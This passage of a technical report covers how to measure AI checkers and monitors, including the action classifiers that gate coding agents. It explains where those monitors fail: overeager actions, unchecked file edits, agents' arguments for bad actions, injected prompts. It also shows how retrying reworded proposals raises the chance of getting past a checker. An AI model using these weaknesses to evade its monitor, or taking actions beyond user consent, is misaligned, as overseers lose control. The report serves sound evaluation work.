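To calculate any of these rates, the developer must know which proposals are wrong. A strong model could write the reference answers cheaply, but it may make some of the same errors as the agent. Suppose the agent made 100 errors and the reference model made 20 of the same ones. The test then treats those 20 proposals as correct and counts only 80 errors. A checker that catches 60 of the 80 and none of the other 20 has a measured miss rate of 25%, but its true miss rate is 40%. If a better checker rejects some of those 20 proposals, the test counts those rejections as false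 alarms.

Asking several models doesn't solve this, since they often repeat each other's confident errors, as Rao and Callison-Burch found. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) acknowledges the problem in its own benchmark. People labelled 15 of the 54 directories of test cases, and a model tuned to match their scores labelled the other 39. The results for those 39 therefore measure agreement with a model.

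Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, analyses what happens when a reference set is "contaminated", meaning that its errors are correlated with errors the judges share. The analysis treats each judge's score as the sum of the work's true quality, a bias common to all judges, and random noise. Suppose the variance of true quality is 1.0 and that of the common bias is 0.8. The covariance between two judges' scores, which measures how much they rise and fall together, is then 1.8. The covariance between a judge and a clean reference is 1.0, because they share only true quality. Subtracting the second covariance from the first correctly gives 0.8 as the variance of the common bias.

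If the reference contains part of the bias, its covariance with the judges might be 1.5, and the same subtraction would give a common bias of only 0.3. The judges would then look much less biased than they are, and nothing in the calculation would show the error.

With at least two judges and two references, it is possible to avoid assuming that either reference is clean:

variance of true quality = (*KP* − *M*₁*M*₂) ÷ (*K* + *P* − *M*₁ − *M*₂)

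*K* is the covariance between judges, *P* is the covariance between the references, and *M*₁ and *M*₂ are each reference's covariance with the judges. If *K* is 1.8, *M*₁ is 1.5, *M*₂ is 1.2 and *P* is 1.125, the formula gives 0.225 ÷ 0.225 = 1.0. This is correct even though both references are contaminated.

This method can't yet certify a real test set. It assumes that the judges share only one bias. Sunkavalli examined two real panels, one of people and one of models from six providers, and both failed a preliminary test of that assumption. If the judges share a second bias, the method may underestimate contamination. In one simulation, the estimate fell from 0.70 to 0.57. A low estimate therefore doesn't prove that a reference set is clean. Contamination also can't be calculated when all the judges and references give ordered grades, which presumably include pass-or-fail verdicts.

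Labels should therefore come from verifiable facts where possible. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) compared the answers under review with answers calculated by a program and found that 20.4% were right. Two small models judged the answers without seeing the calculated ones. One accepted 46% of the wrong answers and put the accuracy at 48%, and the other accepted 58% and put it at 62%. For the catering firm, a program can calculate deadlines and the accounts can supply prices, but a person has to read the notice clauses, without seeing the agent's answer or the checker's verdict.

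Human labels can be wrong too. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reviewed all 291 cases in which an AI judge disagreed with human labels of customer-support answers. In 40 of them, the judge had correctly spotted missing information that people had overlooked. In another 70, people had reported errors because the labelling software garbled currency symbols. Correcting those 110 labels raised the agreement between judge and labels from 0.378 to 0.619 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although the judge's verdicts hadn't changed. A judge and a person can also miss the same error, so a developer who audits labels should recheck a random sample of the cases in which they agreed as well as the disagreements.

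### Scoring the process and the outcome

An agent can work carefully and still fail, or succeed by luck. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a checker that gives two scores to agents that use websites. The process score is the share of points the agent earns on a list of criteria, and the outcome score is a yes-or-no judgement of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. If an agent finds the right product but can't buy it because the site requires a login, it gets full marks for process but fails on outcome. An agent that guessed the 90-day notice period without opening the contract would pass on outcome but do badly on process.

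The checker writes its criteria from the task alone, before it sees what the agent did. When Rosset and colleagues had a model write the criteria and score the agent against them in one step, the model tailored the criteria to the agent's behaviour.

They compared the checker's verdicts with human labels on 140 runs from their own experts and 106 from outside annotators. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

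kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each approve 90% of proposals at random, they agree 82% of the time. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

On outcomes, the checker's agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.64 on the first set and 0.58 on the second. People's agreement with each other on the second set ranged from 0.53 to 0.57. On process, the checker's kappa with people on the second set was 0.43, compared with 0.36 to 0.45 among people. So the checker agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, though that is a modest standard when people often disagree.

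Rosset and colleagues emphasise that the checker rarely passed a failed run. When judging outcomes, it passed 1% of the failed runs in the first set and 8% in the second. But it also rejected 32% and 31% of the successful runs, which a developer would discover only by measuring both error rates.

The outside annotators first labelled each run without seeing the checker's verdict, then reconsidered after reading it. They changed 16.6% of their outcome judgements, nearly always from success to failure. The checker may well have found real failures they had missed, but people also follow wrong suggestions from AI, so the first labels are the safer reference. Labels also depend on how success is defined. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that annotators for another benchmark had called successful, and judged 8 of them to be failures under their own guidelines.

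### Replaying a run

A developer who can restart an agent from any point can test a checker without asking anyone to label its verdicts. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) had agents handle refunds, orders and stock in a simulated online shop. A program then compared the shop's final state with the correct one.

In the live test, a supervisor model followed a recorded run without being told how it ended, and could replace one irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, before it took effect. The software then restored the shop to its state just before that action, carried out the replacement and let the same agent finish the task five times. As a placebo, it also repeated the agent's original action and let the agent finish five times. The supervisor's score is the difference between the two success rates. The placebo is necessary because agents sometimes recover without correction.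 When the software replayed an original action at a random step, the agent still succeeded 27.7% of the time.

Each supervisor saw 62 runs that were going to fail and 25 that were going to succeed:

| Supervisor | Failing runs in which it intervened | Gain in success rate on failing runs (points) | Successful runs in which it intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 | 2 of 25 |
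| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 | 3 of 25 |

All five supervisors had miss rates close to zero, but their interventions raised the success rate by less than 50 points, because a supervisor can object to a failing run without correcting the mistake that makes it fail.

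A checker should also face the same conditions in the test as in use. When GPT-6.1 Sol saw whole runs afterwards and knew they had failed, its corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points, 14.5 more than in the live test. The other three models that took both tests showed no clear difference. Canale and Soulis think GPT-6.1 Sol intervened too early in the live test. It often made the agent read another document, and the agent could then repeat its mistake.

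The researchers also checked whether a supervisor could have scored well by recognising an agent's style instead of judging its work, since one agent had produced 18 of the 25 successful runs and none of the failures. A supervisor that relied on style would raise more false alarms on the other agents' successes. The researchers added six more of those successes for four of the supervisors and found the opposite, with false alarms in 8% of cases for the other agents and 18% for the agent with the most successes.

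The shop is a simulation, and a single agent produced 41 of the 62 failures, so the ranking of supervisors may not hold elsewhere. But the catering firm's developer could still use the method by restoring the agent's session to the point just before it wrote the packaging row, adding the checker's finding, and seeing whether the agent corrects the row more often than without it.

### How many errors a test needs

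Suppose a checker catches all 100 errors in a test. If its true miss rate were 3%, this would still happen by luck 4.8% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰), so the developer can't confidently rule out a miss rate just under 3%. The general formula for the number of errors *n*, all of which the checker must catch, is:

*n* ≥ log *δ* ÷ log(1 − *α*)

Here *α* is the miss rate to rule out and *δ* is the accepted risk of being wrong. At a risk of 5%, *n* is 99 for a miss rate of 3% and 299 for a miss rate of 1%.

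Only errors count toward *n*, not all proposals. If the agent gets 10% of rows wrong and its self-check catches half of those, the developer has to review about 2,000 contracts to find 100 errors that the self-check missed, which would take nearly 170 hours at five minutes per contract. The catering firm's 200 contracts would supply about 10. Even if the checker caught all 10, its miss rate could be as high as 26%. For a more precise estimate, the firm would have to rely on a test by the company that sells the agent, which can pool errors from many customers.

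The cross-table needs a similar number. With 100 errors from each agent, the 18-point excess has a margin of about 9 points in either direction. With 25 from each, the margin is about 18 points, so the excess might not exist.

Repeating a verdict doesn't add new errors to the test, but it does show whether the checker always misses the same ones. Suppose it misses 30% of errors, and the developer has it judge 100 errors twice. If its misses are random, it will miss about 9 errors both times. If it always misses the same ones, it will miss 30 both times. Han turns this into a correlation:

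correlation = (share missed twice − miss rate²) ÷ (miss rate × (1 − miss rate))

If the checker misses 15 errors both times, the correlation is (0.15 − 0.09) ÷ 0.21, or about 0.29. The correlation helps the developer decide whether to run the same checker repeatedly. In Han's example, half of all answers start out wrong, and the checker misses 30% of errors and never rejects a correct answer. If the misses were independent, only 0.2% of the answers that passed five checks would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3, 4.7% would be wrong. Han has tested the method only on simulated data, where two verdicts per error gave a good estimate of the correlation. Identifying errors that a checker will never catch took far more verdicts. With five verdicts per error, those errors looked nearly the same as errors that the checker misses 97% of the time.

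### Checking a run while it is in progress

Some checkers give a score after every step to stop a failing agent early. Scoring more often creates more chances for a false alarm. If a checker wrongly objects to 5% of good steps at random, it will object at least once in 64% of good 20-step runs.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a sequential test, which stays valid however often someone looks at the result. The developer first collects a few hundred finished runs and labels each as a success or a failure. A simple statistical model trained on these runs then calculates, after every step, how many times more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. The developer finds the highest value this ratio reached in each successful run, and sets the alarm threshold high enough that few successful runs would ever cross it. The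 false-alarm rate therefore applies to the whole run, however long it is.

On one set of questions, the researchers set a target false-alarm rate of at most 40%. A checker that used its scores directly caught 84% of failing runs but stopped 60% of successful ones. With E-valuator, the checker caught 78% of failing runs and stopped 31% of successful ones.

The method guarantees a limit only on the false-alarm rate. A developer who cares more about misses can swap the roles of successful and failing runs and cap the miss rate instead, but then nothing limits the false alarms. The formula for *n* applies here too, so if there are too few labelled runs for the chosen limit, E-valuator never raises an alarm. The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble those used to set the threshold.

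### Retesting after a change of model

When the checker changes, the developer can run the new one on the same cases, since the old results no longer apply. One error rate can improve while the other gets worse. Rosset and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in an older checker called WebVoyager. On their first set of runs, its miss rate fell from 45% to 10%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 24% to 44%.

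When the agent changes, the developer has to collect new errors, because the saved ones came from a different model. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), Naagarajan and Streif found that the reference their method learns from successful runs doesn't carry over to a different agent. New errors may also be harder to find if the new agent is better. Canale and Soulis gave a stronger agent 210 attempts at their tasks and found only three failures that it repeated consistently. They couldn't use any of the three, because the agent usually succeeded when they restarted it.

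Providers update the models they serve, so a model can also change without the developer doing anything. Song recorded the model requested for each review but not the version the provider ran. A developer should save the exact version where the provider reports it, and regularly rerun a small fixed part of the test to see whether the rates have changed.

### Signs of a flattering test

Testing a checker on seeded faults can make it look better than it is. If it catches nearly all the seeded faults but far fewer of the agent's real errors, the seeded faults are too easy. Without real errors for comparison, you can't tell whether they are too easy.

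A checker that shares the agent's blind spots also looks better than it is when tested on another model's errors. In the invented cross-table, a checker running on model A misses 20% of agent B's errors but 40% of agent A's. A developer whose agent and checker both run on model A would therefore measure only half the miss rate in use if they tested the checker on agent B's errors.

Another warning sign is that a simple rule does almost as well as the checker. Naagarajan and Streif found that the length of a run's record can be a strong clue to failure, because many failed runs stop early. They recommend reporting how much a checker improves on the best rule of this kind. They also found that at realistic failure rates, only 6% to 25% of a monitor's alarms were correct. A test with equal numbers of good and bad proposals can make false alarms look rarer than they would be in practice. In the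 first section's example, more than a third of the checker's rejections were false alarms, but only about 6% would be in such a test.

A single accuracy figure can also hide large differences between checkers. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models with similar overall scores and found that only 16% to 21% of their errors overlapped on average. GPT-5.4 was strict about code and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while other checkers were more permissive. When Rosset and colleagues changed the model in WebVoyager, its accuracy rose only from 67% to 70%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have thought little had changed.

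## Setting the threshold and handling rejected proposals

A developer who has measured a checker's two error rates can usually still trade one for the other. Most checkers have a threshold, the level of suspicion at which they reject a proposal. If the developer lowers it, the checker misses fewer bad proposals but rejects more good ones. The developer must also decide what happens after a rejection, because an agent that can keep trying will probably get a bad proposal through eventually.

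Claude Code's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review check actions, such as commands, before they run, while Microsoft's Critique checks text before a user reads it. Auto mode might stop an agent from emailing the catering firm's contracts to a stranger, but neither it nor Auto-review would catch a wrong notice period in a table.

### Auto mode's fast filter and second look

When Anthropic first described auto mode in March 2026, the agent could read and search files without review. It could also edit files inside the project, because a programmer can inspect and undo such edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, went for review to a language model that Anthropic calls the classifier.

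The classifier first gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass this fast filter and run. If the filter objects, the model looks at the same material again and reasons about it, and the second verdict decides. Anthropic measured what each stage contributes:

| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
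|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions the filter has stopped, so it can release good actions but can't catch a bad one that the filter let through. Adding this stage removed nearly all the false alarms but more than doubled the misses.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Those may be harder for a classifier to recognise too.

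In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might then overwrite the code's shared history. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

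The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, meaning the exact commands and their contents. Anthropic removes the agent's prose because the agent could use it to argue for a bad action, for example by claiming the user had approved the action earlier. It also removes what the tools return, since planted instructions usually arrive in files and web pages.

The drawback is that the classifier can't trace where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. A checker built this way could read the agent's letter to the packaging supplier but not the contract, so it couldn't find the 90-day clause.

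Anthropic also tried adding the agent's prose and the tool results to the classifier's input. This made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, possibly because a longer record gives the agent's framing more influence. With only the tool calls as input, the classifier missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

Anthropic has since restored some of the missing information without relying on the agent. Before a command runs that would discard unsaved changes to a project, Anthropic's software checks whether such changes exist and passes the result to the classifier. A developer can do the same wherever an ordinary program can look up the fact that the checker needs.

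### What later tests of auto mode measured

In August 2026, Anthropic published results from several further tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had tried synthetic attacks on auto mode and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Over all the attacks, seen and unseen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the unseen attacks is more convincing, because Anthropic couldn't have tailored the classifier to them.

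Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection on Anthropic's behalf. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models with no checker, so auto mode had almost no room to improve the result. The test is more informative about OpenAI's checker, Auto-review. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, although OpenAI has since released a newer version.

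Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode, as graded by a model. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Because all the sessions had been flagged, the percentages don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

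*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less favourable result from an independent test of auto mode in April. The test used 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the classifier did not check. Among the 160 actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of the bad ones and rejected 31.9% of the good ones. That gives a Youden's *J* of −0.02, so the classifier was no better than guessing on these cases.

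Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. Their finding also fits Anthropic's explanation of the misses, which is that the classifier had trouble judging how much the user had consented to. A firm whose staff give agents vague instructions should therefore expect a miss rate well above 17%, and the easiest way to lower it may be to write clearer requests.

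### Auto-review at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can run local commands and edit files in permitted folders. It needs approval to do anything outside the sandbox, such as reach a website. In Auto-review mode, a separate agent decides whether to approve these requests in the user's place. According to OpenAI, this reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation.

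OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, the proposed action, and the relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts but rarely does. This design is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's. OpenAI's reviewer could find out where the job number abc123 came from, but it also reads text in which the agent may argue for its action or an attacker may have planted instructions. The companies' own tests don't settle which design is better, because they used different cases and different models.

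*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how the system works inside OpenAI. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. The agent continued in a safer way after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times.

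The researchers, all at OpenAI, report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox and caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Some of its rejections of real requests may have been correct, so the false-alarm rate is not necessarily 0.9%. Users had approved all the real requests, but people approve dangerous commands too, as Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers showed.

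The second figure corresponds to a miss rate of 9.7%. This is lower than auto mode's 17%, possibly because synthetic cases are easier than real ones. Anthropic's classifier also missed a much smaller share of synthetic data leaks (5.7%) than of real overeager actions, though these were different kinds of harm.

The miss rate also depends on what counts as bad. On synthetic prompt injections, the reviewer caught 99.3% of attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data, but only 90.2% when deletions and tampering were included. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer mostly let the additional cases through because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. A developer can't say whether these were misses without having defined "serious" before the test.

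They also warn that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that it does not check what happens inside the sandbox. If the catering firm kept its contracts there, an agent could overwrite one without review.

### Critique and the rewritten report

Critique is part of Researcher, an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot that writes reports from web pages and a company's own documents. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* explains that a GPT model writes the report and Claude then gives it a second pass. This happens automatically if the company's administrator has allowed Anthropic's models.

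gauravanand (2026), in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a post on Microsoft's blog, describes the second pass in more detail. The reviewer considers whether the sources are reliable, whether the report fully answers the request, and whether a precise citation supports every key claim. It then produces an improved report. The post says that this doesn't turn the reviewer into a second author, but a model that produces the final text is doing at least part of an author's job. In the process Microsoft describes, the improved report goes straight to the user, so nobody checks what the reviewer added. There is also no rejection, and therefore no threshold or retry limit.

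Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks, and ran each task five times. Compared with Researcher using one model, Critique scored 3.33 points higher for breadth and depth of analysis, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. All three gains were statistically significant. But they could come from the extra work as much as from the second model, because the comparison didn't include a second pass by GPT.

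The grader, GPT-5.2, came from the same model family as the writer. If both accepted the same false claim, the report would lose no points for it, so we couldn't tell from the score whether Claude had removed it. Critique's reports score better, but Microsoft gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate for it, so we don't know how many of the errors in a draft survive.

### The threshold in a batch of 10,000 proposals

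Suppose an agent makes 10,000 proposals and 1% of them are bad. The table applies the error rates of auto mode's two designs to this batch:

| | Bad proposals stopped | Bad proposals passed | Good proposals stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 93 | 7 | about 840 |
| Both stages | 83 | 17 | about 40 |

With both stages, about a third of the 123 rejections are false alarms. If only 0.1% of proposals were bad, the checker would reject 8 bad ones and about 40 good ones, so five in six rejections would be false alarms.

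The filter alone would prevent about 10 more misses at the price of about 800 more false alarms, or roughly 77 false alarms for each miss prevented. It is therefore the better choice only if a miss costs more than 77 times as much as a false alarm. In general:

break-even ratio = (share of good proposals × extra false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of bad proposals × reduction in miss rate)

For the batch above, this is (0.99 × 0.081) ÷ (0.01 × 0.104), or about 77. In the catering firm's table, where 10% of rows are wrong, the same error rates give a ratio of about 7.

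Auto mode's error rates won't apply to contracts, but the firm can use its own rates in the formula. If the office manager spends five minutes opening a contract for each false alarm, a ratio of 7 means that the stricter setting is worthwhile whenever an error would be worse than losing 35 minutes of her time. Nearly every contract meets that condition, and the £40,000 packaging contract easily does.

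The calculation assumes that every false alarm does the same harm. In practice, someone who has opened 20 flagged contracts and found nothing wrong may stop looking carefully and miss real problems. For its automatic code reviewer, OpenAI chose "high-signal" settings, which favour fewer and more reliable objections. It also found that when the reviewer could search the whole project and run the code, it caught more errors and a larger share of its objections were justified. Changing the threshold can't improve both at once, so a developer should first see whether the checker lacks a document or tool.

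### What to send back after a rejection

When Auto mode or Auto-review rejects a proposal, it gives the agent a reason and tells it to look for a safer way and not to reach the same result by a workaround. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex then found an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. Many false alarms therefore cause little disruption, because the agent takes another route and nobody has to intervene.

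Auto-review returns a written rationale, whereas in most sessions auto mode now names only the rule that the action broke, such as the one against sending data outside. A short reason makes it harder for the agent to word its next attempt persuasively, but it also gives an honest agent less help. Cuadron and Gupta's results suggest that a reason should at least identify the fault.

For proposals about facts, a counterexample such as the notice clause usually does this best. It reveals the right number but leaves the agent to correct the row, the deadline and the letter. If the checker changed the 30 to 90 itself, the letter might keep its date of 16 November, and nobody would be responsible for noticing. After the agent makes its corrections, the checker should review the whole row again, since an agent can introduce one error while fixing another.

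If a check times out or returns something unreadable, the safest response is to hold the proposal without recording a rejection. Anthropic denies an action if the server gives no verdict on it. OpenAI reports timeouts separately and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe. Otherwise the agent might abandon a good proposal because of a network fault.

### Limiting the retries

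An agent may respond to a rejection by rewording a bad proposal instead of fixing it. If the checker has a 17% miss rate and judges each version independently, the chance that at least one of three versions passes is:

1 − 0.83³ = 0.43

The 17% risk has become 43%. With ten tries it would be 84%.

Real tries aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. If the checker reliably recognises a particular error, it will reject every version that contains it, so retrying won't help the agent. But the agent also learns from each reason what the checker objects to. If it used this to find wording the checker accepts, it could do better than 43% without intending to deceive anyone.

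Auto mode and Auto-review both limit retries. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and asks the user about each action. Auto-review interrupts the agent's work after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The limits of 20 and ten are necessary because the count of consecutive denials resets whenever an action passes, and an agent usually takes many harmless actions between attempts at a risky one.

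Even a limit of three leaves a 43% risk under these assumptions. Allowing only one retry would reduce it to 31%, and sending the first rejection to a person would keep it at 17%. A developer could also count attempts at the same result instead of all rejections. Three attempts to cancel the packaging contract with the wrong notice period would then reach the limit, however many other rows passed in between.

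A limit also requires somebody to take over when the agent reaches it. In the first version of auto mode, a run with no user present ended at the limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. This is convenient for a long overnight job, but it may leave the agent free to try again. Stopping the task and leaving a message is safer for unattended work with high stakes.

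When a person takes over, their approval should cover as little as possible. OpenAI lets a user approve one denied action for one retry. The reviewer takes the approval into account but can still refuse if company policy doesn't allow users to override that kind of denial. In auto mode, a user who wants to clear a block has to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" doesn't name the branch, so it isn't enough. The office manager should approve a particular letter to a particular supplier, because a general instruction to go ahead with the cancellations could release letters she hasn't read.

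### What to tell the user

Users need to know that a checker has reviewed a proposal, but a label with only the word "checked" may lead them to read less carefully. Microsoft says that Critique makes reports "easier to trust". That helps readers only to the extent that the reports are also more accurate. If a reader who used to follow up the citations now relies on the second model to do it, the errors that Critique misses become more dangerous.

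None of the three companies has published a measurement of this effect. The closest evidence in this report comes from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, whose participants were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted when those answers came with a checklist with green ticks. A "checked" label would probably have a similar effect, though the size of that effect is unknown.

A more useful note describes what the checker compared and what it did not check. For the catering firm, it might read: "The checker compared the notice periods with the signed contracts. It confirmed 178 at once and 12 after correction, and 10 were illegible. It did not check supplier quality." If tests suggest that about five wrong rows still get through, the note should also include that.

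The 12 corrected rows deserve a separate mention because a proposal that passes after a rejection is much more likely to be bad than one that passes the first time. In the batch of 10,000 with both stages, 17 of the 9,877 proposals that pass the first time are bad, or about 1 in 580. Suppose the agent fixes half of the 83 bad proposals that the checker rejected, then resubmits all 83 along with the 40 good ones that were also rejected. About 88 of these 123 will pass, and about 7 of the 88 will be bad, or 1 in 12. A user who has time to read only some of the proposals should start with those that passed after a rejection.

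Auto mode keeps a list of recently blocked actions that the user can open. Microsoft offers something similar for text in a separate mode, Model Council, where GPT and Claude each write a full report on the same question. A summary shows where the reports agree and differ. Readers can use the differences to decide which claims to check. Agreement is weaker evidence, since two models often make the same mistake.

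### Cost and delay against the stakes

Every check takes time and money, so developers often leave certain actions unreviewed. Auto mode's fast filter keeps the average cost of a check low, and the second stage can reuse most of the first stage's work. Each check still delays the action. Anthropic no longer charges for the classifier on several of its plans, but on some others its use counts toward the customer's bill.

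Anthropic let edits to project files skip the classifier, partly to avoid this delay. This exemption contributed to the high overall miss rate in the tests by Ji and colleagues. A developer who exempts a class of proposals should therefore still include that class in the test and count every bad proposal in it as a miss.

If too many routine requests need review, OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox to allow those particular actions rather than training the reviewer to approve them. These exceptions have to be narrow. A rule that allows the command for running a program's tests is fairly safe, but one that allows every command beginning with "python" permits nearly anything.

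People's time usually costs more than the checker's. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) explains that the team looks for the least human review time that doesn't increase incidents or reverts (changes later undone). This ties the amount of review to what goes wrong. It works best when errors are frequent and show up quickly. A firm could cut its review of contracts in September and see no increase in problems until the first supplier rejected a letter in November. The method also can't show whether reviewers would have stopped a disaster that happens once in ten years.

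Anthropic describes auto mode, with its 17% miss rate, as a substantial improvement for someone who would otherwise let the agent run with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every action. The same checker can therefore be good enough for a test copy of a database but not for the live one.

The catering firm has an easier choice than a programmer whose agent takes hundreds of actions in a session. It needs only 200 checks a year, and they can take all night without harming anyone. It can therefore have the checker open every contract, use the stricter threshold and send every second rejection to the office manager. For contracts above, say, £5,000 a year, she could open the document herself whenever the checker objects or can't verify something.

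The packaging contract will still renew if its rejected row waits in a queue, so the firm should put rejected rows at the top of the table rather than leave them out. Each should show the earliest deadline found by the agent or the checker, and the office manager should get a reminder well before that date. For the packaging contract, the two dates are 2 October and 1 December, and she should work to 2 October until she has read the clause.
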